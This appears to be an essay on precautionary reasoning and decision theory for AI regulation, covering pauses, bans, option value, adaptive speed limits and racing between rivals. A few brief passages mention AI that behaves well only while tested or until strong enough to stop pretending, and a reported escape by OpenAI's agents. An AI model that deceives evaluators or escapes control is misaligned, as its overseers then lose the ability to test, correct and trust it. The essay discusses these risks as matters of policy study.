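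Any rule for approving AI systems will block some harmless ones or let some dangerous ones through, so regulators must decide which mistake they would rather make. Toxicologists usually prefer false alarms, and set the limit for people at a hundredth of the dose of a chemical that laboratory animals tolerate. AI regulators can't calculate a similar safety margin, because nobody knows how test results from today's models carry over to much more capable ones.

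### Rules that forbid every choice

Cass Sunstein argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that strong versions of the precautionary principle defeat themselves. Because there are risks on all sides, they forbid every imaginable step, "including no step at all". Anyone who follows a strong version must reject full-speed AI development, which might end in extinction. They must also reject a ban, because patients might die waiting for cures and enforcement might require a surveillance state or a war. Pacing reduces both dangers but eliminates neither, so they must reject it too.

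Weak versions such as Rio's avoid this problem, but critics call them trivial, since no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel replies that they rule out decision procedures that stall whenever the science is unsettled. This matters for AI because a regulator who waited for proof that machines could seize control might not get it until they had done so.

Several attempts to defend the strong versions fail. One is to ignore any threat with too little evidence behind it, but this doesn't help if the evidence that a ban would do harm is as good as the evidence for the threat. Another is to consider only the danger at hand, so that a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection need not think about resistant bacteria. Steel objects that doctors setting a general policy on antibiotics plainly should. A government also can't argue that it only has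 to avoid doing harm itself, because imposing a ban is one of its own actions.

### Preparing for the worst case

The environmental philosopher Stephen Gardiner keeps a strong rule but limits its use. The rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one investment pays either 7 or 6, depending on the weather, and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin favours the investment that pays 7 or 6, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. This would be foolish if bad weather had only a 1 percent chance. In 2006 Gardiner therefore borrowed conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, and recommended maximin only when:

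1. nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence;
2. people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
4. those outcomes are realistic.

Full speed could have unacceptable outcomes, but whether those outcomes are realistic is disputed, and estimates of their probability run from zero to near certainty. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because it fails for anyone with a disease that AI might cure. A healthy thirty-year-old in a rich country could still use Gardiner's rule to prefer a short pause to full speed. The condition would fail for far more people under an eighty-year ban, since most people would need one of those cures before the ban ended.

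Steel objects that conditions like these make the choice too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires very little sacrifice, almost any rule will favour it. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that no single formula can capture what careful people do.

Real precautions have drawbacks and may not work, so rules that all sound cautious can lead to different choices. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save it, but might be unnecessary or useless, and would do some harm to animals that drink there. In this example, the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

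| | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people should do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of treating the lake is −17. Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Doing nothing could leave people 7 points worse off than treating the lake, while treating it could leave them at most 5 points worse off than doing nothing, so under this rule they should treat it.

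A pause in AI resembles the treatment. It might prevent a catastrophe, it might be unnecessary, or the catastrophe might happen anyway. The last outcome is the worst because people would suffer the harms of both the pause and the catastrophe, so a strict follower of maximin should reject a pause and continue at full speed. Minimax regret favours the pause as long as the catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as the pause. Hansson thought maximin was the properly cautious rule, but few people who fear AI would follow it here.

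### Making a precaution pass its own test

Steel answers the charge that precaution leads to paralysis with two requirements. Consistency means that the standard of harm and evidence used to justify a precaution must also be applied to the harms the precaution itself might cause. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome precaution that passes this test. To set the standard, officials choose a safety target and then accept the weakest evidence of harm that still leaves them at least one action the standard allows.

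Suppose the precautionary principle is applied with the aim of avoiding a billion deaths, and any scientifically plausible mechanism counts as evidence. Developing AI at full speed fails this test because researchers have described several ways a superintelligence might kill everybody. A worldwide ban backed by military force also fails, because bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war. Steel gives preemptive war as an example of something the principle might be unable to justify.

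A peaceful ban passes the test at first. But if AI could have prevented all 62 million deaths a year, sixteen years of the ban would mean about a billion preventable deaths. A short pause and pacing both pass. If they reduced the danger equally, pacing would be more efficient because it gives up fewer of AI's potential benefits.

Whether a policy passes Steel's test depends heavily on which harms officials count. Even a peaceful eighty-year ban may pass if they count only human extinction, but no policy passes if they count any avoidable death. The test is still useful because advocates of a ban have to state which harms they count and then judge the ban by that standard, and accelerationists must do the same for full-speed development.

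### Buying time, and avoiding ruin

Sunstein also proposed narrower rules to replace the ones he had attacked. One of them, from *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), is that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for the ability to prevent it later. For AI, that could mean building the means to stop, such as outside testing or the chips Buterin suggested for a "soft pause", before deciding whether to stop. Developing AI at full speed without those means would break this rule. An immediate ban would go further than the rule requires, and would break it if governments couldn't later lift the ban.

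For catastrophes, Sunstein recommends special precautions against the worst case, partly because people tend not to grasp how much an enormous but unlikely loss matters. He adds that removing the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves. Anyone who follows this rule should reject full speed without safeguards, but could support a ban only if they thought the war, surveillance and lost cures it might bring were lesser dangers than the catastrophe it would prevent.

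In 2014 Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three colleagues argued that one kind of loss should never enter such a comparison. They distinguish harm that stays local from ruin, which spreads through a whole system and leaves no way back. Imagine a gambler who stakes everything on each bet, with a 60 percent chance of doubling the money and a 40 percent chance of losing it all. Every bet raises the gambler's average wealth by 20 percent. Yet after ten bets, the chance of having any money left is 0.6 percent. In general, if each gamble carries a chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n gambles is

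1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If each gamble carries a 1 percent chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is 63 percent after a hundred gambles and over 99 percent after five hundred. Taleb and his colleagues conclude that no benefit can justify taking such risks repeatedly, and that whoever proposes them must show that ruin won't follow.

If AI development goes at full speed, each new generation may be another gamble of this kind, so their argument favours a ban until developers can show that it isn't. But the formula assumes that every gamble is equally risky. If the first carries a 1 percent risk and the risk halves each time after that, the total never exceeds 2 percent. Banning AI wouldn't end the gambling either, because the world would still risk nuclear war and engineered pandemics every year. The argument from ruin is therefore strong against an endless series of equally dangerous models,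 but much weaker against a few careful steps to a safer world. It also counts against any ban that could turn into a permanent worldwide tyranny.

### Which gains and losses are certain

Critics of AI often complain that companies are trading certain damage for speculative gains. Whether the critics are right depends on which gains and damage they compare.

| | Damage already measured | Catastrophe conjectured |
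|---|---|---|
| **Gains already seen** | Working code and new proofs, against electricity use and students who learn less | Working code and new proofs, against human extinction |
| **Gains promised** | Cures for most diseases, against electricity use and students who learn less | Cures for most diseases, against human extinction |

The objection that AI development accepts likely damage for the sake of uncertain gains fits a town that must give up its groundwater now because a company promises that AI will cure cancer. It doesn't fit a proposal to stop a useful coding tool for fear of extinction, because there the gain is certain and the harm speculative. In other cases, the gain and the harm are about equally certain. Teachers can measure both how much a chatbot helps students practise and whether it worsens their exam results, while the end of ageing and the end of humanity are both conjectures.

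The cause of measured damage can also be uncertain. For example, there is a real shortfall in young Americans' employment in jobs exposed to AI, but nobody has shown how much of it AI caused.

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes a quarrel between people who study present harms, such as bias and lost privacy, and people who study the risk of extinction. Meredith Whittaker, in the first group, called the extinction risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Many of her allies say warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Häggström cites two early studies that suggest the reverse, though neither is conclusive. One found that attention to AI ethics rose during 2023 after prominent warnings about extinction, and the other found that people who had read about AI safety became more willing to support work on present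 harms.

The case for taking extinction seriously, as Häggström sets it out, starts from the claims that people can build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power, and that they can do it fairly soon. It then adds that such machines may have goals that conflict with ours unless somebody makes sure they don't. The most ambitious promises about AI rest on much the same claims about ability. Let q be the chance that such machines arrive soon, r the chance that they then kill everyone, G the promised gain and L the loss. On average,

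promised gain = q(1 − r)G and conjectured loss = qrL.

Because q appears in both, doubting that such machines are coming reduces the promise and the danger equally. An investor who expects AI to cure most diseases can't dismiss extinction by saying that machines will never be that capable. They have to argue that r is small, meaning that the machines will have safe goals or people will be able to control them. If q is very small, though, the measured gains and damage matter most, and advocates on both sides are spending too much time on superintelligence.

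### Averages and unknown odds

All these comparisons can be made by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. Suppose a two-year delay would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 9 percent, saving 80 million lives on average. About 124 million people die in two years, so the delay would save more lives than it loses unless AI would have prevented nearly two thirds of those deaths.

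But a guess of 10 percent counts the same in the sum as the known odds of a roulette wheel, and most people treat the two differently. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". They choose the bet with known odds both times, even though the first choice makes sense if they expect fewer than 30 black balls and the second only if they expect more than 30.

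People who dislike unknown odds can judge each danger at the pessimistic end of its range. If estimates of the extinction risk at full speed run from 1 to 25 percent, the middle of the range implies about a billion deaths on average and the top implies two billion. But the harm from delay is uncertain too. If AI might prevent anywhere from none to half of the world's 62 million deaths a year, each year of delay means 15.5 million preventable deaths at the middle of the range and 31 million at the top. Using the pessimistic estimates roughly doubles both harms, so it barely changes how they compare.

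Aversion to unknown odds therefore favours delay only if people know less about the danger from AI than about the danger from delay. That is probably true of a short pause, because people have always lived without superintelligence, but less clearly true of a long ban, because nobody has ever run a worldwide authority with the power to enforce one.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Maximizing expected value leads to bad decisions when somebody can keep raising the stakes. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with a trillion years of happy life. You are almost sure he is lying, but whatever small chance you give him, he can promise enough extra years that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Either side of the AI debate could do the same by describing a vast future that the other side's policy, whether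 full speed or a ban, has a tiny chance of destroying.

The usual defence is to ignore dangers that are too far-fetched. The philosopher Hopster notes that writers on precaution have several names for this, including the "anti-paranoia requirement". But with a numerical cut-off, the ignored risks can add up. Someone who ignores every one-in-a-million risk, and takes a million independent ones, has a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. It is safer to ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen, and to add up similar risks before deciding whether they are negligible.

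*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) makes a weak evolutionary case for caution about artificial general intelligence. Klotz argues that intelligence may be bad for survival, since horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten themselves. He infers a duty of caution even about artificial general intelligence that shares human values. But he compares a whole family of crab species with a single species of ape, and primates as a group have lasted more than 50 million years. His argument is a fair reason to question whether more intelligence is always better, but it would be a poor reason for a ban, which he doesn't propose.

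Fear of extinction from AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging if the risk is anywhere near 10 percent. Few people would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Pascal's mugging is a problem for people who think the risk is minute and still want to give up a great deal to reduce it.

### Losses that have no price

Some critics object to putting these losses in the same sum. American regulators value a life by looking at what people accept for taking risks. If workers get an extra $600 a year for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, a life is valued at $6 million. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (Sunstein, 2005) reviews Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling's criticism of this method in their book *Priceless*. They point out that workers may have no safer job to choose. Some studies also find that Black workers get less extra pay for danger than white workers do, but this doesn't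 mean their lives are worth less. And countries ban whaling because they think it wrong, without calculating what each family would pay to save a whale.

Sunstein agrees that people's judgments as citizens can differ from their choices as shoppers, and that regulators should protect poor people who can't pay much for safety. But he thinks officials with no sense of costs and benefits are making "a stab in the dark", and he would use maximin only when regulators can't assign probabilities.

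The idea that some losses outweigh any possible gain is at least coherent. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson proved that a simple precautionary rule contradicts three conditions that look reasonable. One of them is that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly offset any reduction in the chance of a good one. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, replies that people who care about precaution have no reason to accept this condition, because they think fatal outcomes differ in kind from the rest.

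With AI, however, both speed and delay can lead to deaths. Refusing to put a price on life doesn't help in choosing between deaths caused by AI and deaths among people waiting for a cure. Those who refuse still need to ask how likely each loss is.

### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Adding up deaths also ignores whether people chose the risk. Ackerman and Heinzerling note that people worry less about X-rays, which they choose, than about pesticides and polluted air, which they can't easily control. The two also criticize cost-benefit analysis for ignoring who gains and who is harmed, for example when a toxic landfill goes into a poor neighbourhood.

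AI also benefits some people while harming others. Shareholders and subscribers gain early, while much of the measured damage falls on people who live near data centres or are looking for a first job. Governments can correct some of this unfairness by taxing those who gain and compensating those who lose, but they couldn't do so after human extinction because there would be no survivors to compensate.

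Consent is harder to arrange. The Wingspread statement says that decisions must include everyone who might be affected, which in the case of extinction means everyone alive. If each person had a veto, a single objector could stop AI, and a single patient who might die without it could stop a ban.

A majority vote avoids the deadlock but exposes the minority to a risk they rejected. Suppose 60 percent of the world's people voted to accept a 5 percent risk of extinction. The expected deaths among the 3.2 billion who voted against it would be 160 million. Children would bear the same risk without having a vote.

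Majorities already impose dangers on everyone when they build roads or go to war. But voters can usually reverse such decisions, and people who lose one vote may win the next. Extinction would rule out both, so a bare majority has a much weaker claim to risk extinction than to build a road. It has a better claim to impose a pause, because a later majority could lift it, though too late for patients who died in the meantime.

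Hansson offers a more useful test than counting votes. He thinks exposing people to a risk is acceptable if the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Traffic roughly passes this test because the people it endangers also need ambulances and deliveries. Developing AI at full speed might pass for a poor patient if the resulting cures were cheap, but not if they reached only the rich. A pause would be easier to defend to that patient if governments spent heavily on ordinary medicine in the meantime. Nobody now guarantees cheap cures or that spending, and a few companies are deciding for everyone how fast to proceed.

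### Four past decisions

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel found that governments have often responded too late to dangerous products. He also found that many supposed cases of excessive precaution had involved no regulation, and that most of the rest had done little harm. In one of them, the American government only required a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. This comparison may understate the harm from excessive precaution, though, because victims of a bad product can come forward, whereas nobody can identify the patients whom an abandoned drug would have saved.

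Asbestos clearly shows the harm that haste can do. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that its dust was harming workers, but Britain didn't ban it completely until 1999. It still kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide. The Rio version of the precautionary principle would have been enough to justify ventilation and masks early on, since they were cheap and the only excuse for waiting was incomplete proof.

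Britain also declared beef safe too hastily during the epidemic of mad cow disease, or BSE. In 1989 government advisers thought the disease very unlikely to harm people, but warned that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". Ministers mostly heeded the reassurance. Officials banned cattle brains and spinal cords from food later that year, but enforced the ban poorly, and 178 people in Britain eventually died of the human form. Boyer-Kassem cites the link between BSE and human disease as a surprise that nobody had listed in advance, but the advisers had listed it by 1989. The case fits Gardiner's conditions well, because nobody knew the odds, the harm was realistic and people gave up little by not eating cattle brains.

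The Philippines' handling of genetically modified crops shows how precaution can lead to deaths. Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business*, say the country's Supreme Court was the first in the world to rule against such crops on the basis of the precautionary principle. The court later reversed its ruling, but in 2024 an appeals court used similar reasoning to stop farmers growing Golden Rice, which is engineered to supply vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds at least 250,000 children a year worldwide, and about half of them die within a year. Slow breeding work caused much of the rice's earlier delay, so precaution is responsible for only part of the loss.

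**Japan's nuclear shutdown** is the closest of the four cases to a pause in AI. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its reactors until their operators could meet stricter safety rules, and none restarted under those rules until 2015. Power companies burned imported fuel instead, which raised electricity prices, and people heated their homes less. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths from cold in 21 cities by 2014. The government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident.

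Putting the whole burden of proof on developers would have worked well for asbestos and beef, but badly for the rice and the reactors. Taleb and his colleagues' argument doesn't apply to asbestos, beef or reactors, since they regard such harm as local. They do apply it to modified crops, and decades of safe harvests don't refute them, because they are worried about a rare disaster that might not have happened yet. But the same reasoning would apply equally well to almost any new crop.

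Steel's test does best. Masks and a well-enforced ban on cattle brains endangered nobody, so they pass. Banning the rice and closing every reactor at once both fail, because each put lives at risk by the very standard meant to justify it. Japan could have inspected its reactors a few at a time and kept the rest running. The test is easier to apply with hindsight, because few people in 2011 were thinking about cold homes.

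## Whether waiting teaches more than going ahead

Officials can sometimes put off a decision until they know more. Two papers published in 1974 showed that the usual way of comparing costs and benefits undervalues that option. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the development of wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Both papers found that if a step can't be undone and waiting brings information, a test that replaces each uncertain outcome with its average favours the step too often.

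### A worked example

Suppose a company can deploy a powerful AI system now or in a year, and can't take it back afterwards. Deploying now earns 10 during the year. After that the system either gains 100 or loses 80, at even odds. Deploying now is therefore worth, on average,

10 + ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 = 20.

Waiting forgoes the 10. A plain cost-benefit test replaces the later gain or loss with its average, which is also 10, so waiting seems to be worth only 10 and the company deploys. But if the company learns the truth during the year, it will deploy only in the good case, and waiting is worth

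½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50.

The plain test missed 40, the option value of waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula:

option value = average of the best choices − best of the average choices.

The value of learning the truth can't be negative, because someone who learns it can still do what they would have done anyway. It matters here only because deployment is irreversible. If the company could withdraw a bad system before it lost the 80, deploying now would be worth 60, and waiting would just lose the first year's 10.

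A year's wait might also teach nothing. If it reveals the truth only with probability q, waiting is worth

50q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 40q,

which beats 20 when q is above 0.25. If the delay itself does irrecoverable harm worth 20, because people die whom the system would have saved, q must exceed 0.75.

These thresholds come from a simple rule. A company that would otherwise deploy should wait if

q × average loss avoided > earnings forgone + harm done by delay.

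The possible gain of 100 doesn't appear in the rule, because waiting only postpones it. So a bigger gain is no reason to hurry unless delay destroys part of it, which happens when people die before it arrives. The 62 million people who die in a year are about 0.8 percent of everyone alive, so if the gain is a long life for everybody, a year's delay forfeits 0.8 percent of it. With a possible gain of 1,000 instead of 100, the delay forfeits 4 on average, and q must exceed 0.35. With a possible gain of 10,000, it forfeits 40 on average, and no lesson would justify the wait unless the possible loss were also larger than 80.

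Nobody has measured q for AI. Amodei in effect thinks q was close to zero in 2023 and is much higher now. Bostrom's safety tests are one way to raise q, but a model that behaves well only while researchers are testing it would lower q without anybody noticing.

### Limits of the argument for waiting

Going ahead can still be the right choice when option value is above zero. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended the 1974 result against a critic who had confused a positive option value with waiting being the right choice. They subtract option value from the value of the irreversible step. In the example they would subtract 40q, and the company should deploy if 20 − 40q is still more than 10.

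Waiting can also close off choices. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that someone who delays may miss the best moment to act. If a regulator waits five years to write a safety standard, every laboratory may already have built its systems without one.

Expecting to learn more about a danger can even be a reason to take fewer precautions today. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) compare two societies, one of which will soon know more about a danger. That society may sensibly spend less on precautions now and save its money for the protection it turns out to need. But doing less now also leaves it facing more danger later, which is a reason to do more now, and either effect can be larger. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping choices open holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails for people who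 are very reluctant to move consumption from one year to another. People who badly need what AI offers this year may be among them.

The most serious limit on what waiting can teach is that some knowledge comes only from use. Fisher and Hanemann note that nobody can be sure there is oil off the coast of California until somebody drills, whereas biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without clearing the forest. They think most environmental decisions are like the forest case. Even when a decision is more like the oil case, a small trial, such as a few exploratory wells, may be enough.

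Researchers can study some effects of AI before it is widely used, but others may appear only afterward. They can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people make a virus. Testing whether chatbots harm learning requires real classrooms, but the Turkish experiment needed only about a thousand students. The effect on young people's careers may not show until thousands of employers have changed how they hire, and by then it would be hard to reverse.

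### Going slowly while society learns

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the argument for waiting to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses. It would then do damage in every industry that had adopted it, and some of those industries could not switch back.

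If a disaster is coming, it is equally likely to arrive in any year that hasn't already had it, so each quiet year is a little evidence that none is coming. Let μ be the chance that one is on its way, μ<sub>0</sub> that chance at the start, and λ the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive. After t quiet years,

μ/(1 − μ) = e<sup>−λt</sup> × μ<sub>0</sub>/(1 − μ<sub>0</sub>).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ<sub>0</sub> is 20 percent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. As μ falls, industries should switch one at a time, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

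Acemoglu and Lensman also suppose that the damage would be one to five times an industry's output, and that half of the industries using the new technology couldn't switch back. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, the last industry should switch after about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 percent, the last should switch after almost 60. By their formula, the first industries should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. Adoption should therefore start sooner when the new technology grows faster, but take much longer to reach every industry.

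This result is odd, since a better technology would seem to be a reason to hurry. It holds because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because most of the benefits in a fast-growing economy lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. The result reverses if the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output.

Without intervention, firms would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry could correct this. Where governments can't set such taxes, they could keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

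Whether a short delay does little harm depends on whose losses count. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has a single household that never dies, so it leaves out people who would die before the benefits arrive, and those are the deaths accelerationists care about most. The model also slows only the use of the technology while the technology itself keeps improving, so it supports cautious deployment much better than a pause in research. The 40-year figure is only an illustration, and a higher λ would mean faster learning and a shorter schedule overall.

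### Learning by deploying

In that model, quiet years are just as informative if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who adopt AI.

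Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but also does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, with no discounting. People who can't learn whether it is harmful should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. If they can learn by using it and then withdraw it, they should adopt it at any chance below 40 percent. At exactly 40 percent, they lose 0.6 on average in the first period, since 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.6. They have a 60 percent chance of finding that AI is safe and keeping it, so they gain 0.6 on average in the second period, which offsets the loss.

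When nobody can withdraw the technology, a partial trial may be best. At a 20 percent chance of harm, people who can't learn more about the harm should adopt AI fully, while those who can should begin with two thirds of possible users. At 28 percent, people who can't learn more should not adopt it at all, and those who can should begin with about 43 percent of possible users. Learning therefore reduces early adoption among optimists and increases it among some pessimists. The table shows how much learning changes early adoption.

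| | People can withdraw AI | People can't withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use reveals harm | Everyone adopts faster, or as fast | Optimists slow down; some pessimists speed up |
| Time reveals harm | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for products such as drugs, but less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how millions of people behave. He is mostly thinking of job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, after which people can still act on what they learn. His case for early adoption doesn't extend to a fault that would kill everyone in the first period.

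In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred warn of one danger of waiting. If governments ban the deployment of AI while research continues, people may suddenly meet very capable systems when the ban ends, without having tested weaker ones in ordinary life. Job losses would also come all at once. A company that wants to learn by waiting should therefore slow its research along with its releases, or keep releasing models in small steps.

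### A speed limit that moves

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm and the regulator both learn from scaling up and from the passage of time, but the firm may know more. The technology is either good, so that every increase helps society, or bad, so that every increase does harm.

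An adaptive speed limit is a cap on the technology's scale in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator might let a system reach ten million users this year and a hundred million next year, but hold it at ten million if something goes wrong. It sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given what it knows now. The firm may stay below the cap and pays no tax for doing so.

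Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule has the best possible worst case. Society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had run the technology, whatever the firm privately knows and however much it favours gains over harms. No tax or other cap can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then nobody could improve on the regulator's own best plan.

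The harder part of the proof is showing that the cap always delivers that much. If the firm goes up to the cap, it is following the regulator's plan. If it stops short, it has either learned something discouraging or expects to learn something useful by waiting. Since the firm is at least as keen on risk as society is, any reason strong enough to hold back the firm is also strong enough for society.

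The adaptive speed limit also has an advantage when regulators can change their policy. They may later want to drop a policy they have announced, and a firm that expects this can act to influence the next one. If the technology has only a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has the best worst case and that the regulator would never have reason to replace.

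All this assumes that the firm gains when society gains and loses when society loses, even if it cares much less about the losses. A firm that profits from harm breaks that assumption, as does a drug company that holds back a cure because it would compete with the company's older product. The regulator can learn nothing about danger from that drug company's delay.

The proof also requires a regulator who can see how far the firm has scaled and can enforce the cap every time. This is easier when the cap is on user numbers than when it is on a laboratory's internal work. The model has only one firm, so no rival can gain by ignoring the limit. The guarantee is an average calculated from the regulator's own starting beliefs, so it doesn't protect regulators who badly underestimate the danger, and they will set the cap too high.

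Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a six-month pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems hadn't done significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. News like that should tighten an adaptive limit, though it doesn't prove the 2023 call was right.

### Whether small failures prevent large ones

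People who favour learning by deploying usually hope that small accidents will teach enough to prevent large ones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, have a different reason to prefer early failures, which is that they do less damage. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher, so she will fall further, and it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that safety measures for AI may work like the chalk:

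1. An AI system will eventually fail badly, for example by killing 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.
5. So people shouldn't make AI safer.

Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle, and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. Premise 1 is the best candidate, since good safety measures might prevent the failure altogether. Suppose an unprotected system is certain to fail early and kill 10,000 people, and a protected one would kill a million if it failed later. Protection saves lives on average if it cuts the chance of failure below 1 percent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can make safeguards that reliable, because fallible people have to build and run them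 and one short lapse would be enough to cause a failure. Their reply is strong if AI goes on getting more powerful forever, but weaker if people are willing to stop at some level.

They accept that Premise 2 has exceptions. Handles fixed to the cliff would make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down. Similarly, tools that limit the damage from an AI failure could also make a failure less likely.

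Cappelen and colleagues also consider the objection that a larger first failure might teach more. A climber who breaks her ankle will change how she climbs, while one who slides off at four feet may not. They answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, but this assumes that she learns nothing between climbs, which is the point in dispute. Their better answer is that organisations are slow to apply what they learn, and AI may have changed by the time they do.

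History supports that second answer. In 1983 engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania found that lowering its control rods could briefly raise its power. The designers told other stations with the same type of reactor, but nobody fixed the rods, and three years later the fault contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl. People did learn from the Comet's crashes, because investigators recovered the wreckage and published what they found.

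Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest using AI accidents to win support for a ban, though they stress that they don't want anyone to cause one. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, and a very large one may come too late. A dangerous model might also give no warning, behaving well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. People can therefore learn useful lessons from small failures about clumsy or careless systems, but little about deceptive ones.

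### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects both waiting and going ahead. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that an early British royal commission on motor cars thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Cities had grown up around the car before anyone could measure what exhaust fumes did to children.

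If the missing knowledge comes only from wide use, waiting won't supply it, and by the time we get it from going ahead, we've lost the chance to act on it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue similarly that AI becomes harder to get rid of as more of the economy uses it.

Having another design to switch to also helps. Gans cites research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor and designs that might have been safer or more efficient were passed over. He fears the same will happen with AI, because companies and scientists concentrate on the few designs that do best on current tests. He wants governments to fund other designs even while one dominates the market, so that regulators have an alternative if the dominant one proves harmful.

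Collingridge advised people to stop relying on forecasts and choose technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and easy to correct. Choosing such technologies can matter as much as speed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can make copies that nobody can recall. But published weights also let thousands of outside researchers look for faults, so faults may take longer to find in the model that is easier to withdraw.

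## Slowing down when rivals may not

An adaptive speed limit works well when there is one firm to limit. Several companies and at least two countries are now building advanced AI, and each has to consider what the others will do if it slows down. "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others," as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) puts it. The argument against stopping alone runs roughly as follows:

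1. Somebody will soon be able to build AI that lets whoever controls it dominate everyone else.
2. If we slow down, our rivals won't.
3. They will then gain that power instead of us.
4. For us, that would be worse than the extra danger from racing.
5. So we shouldn't slow down.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct a similar argument from statements by company heads and American officials, and then argue against it. A commission that advises Congress, for instance, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The argument depends heavily on premise 2, and whether that premise is true depends partly on what the rivals believe about us.

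### A dilemma at first, a problem of trust later

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model to examine why.

In one model, two firms each improve their technology until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm keeps going, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both stop, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

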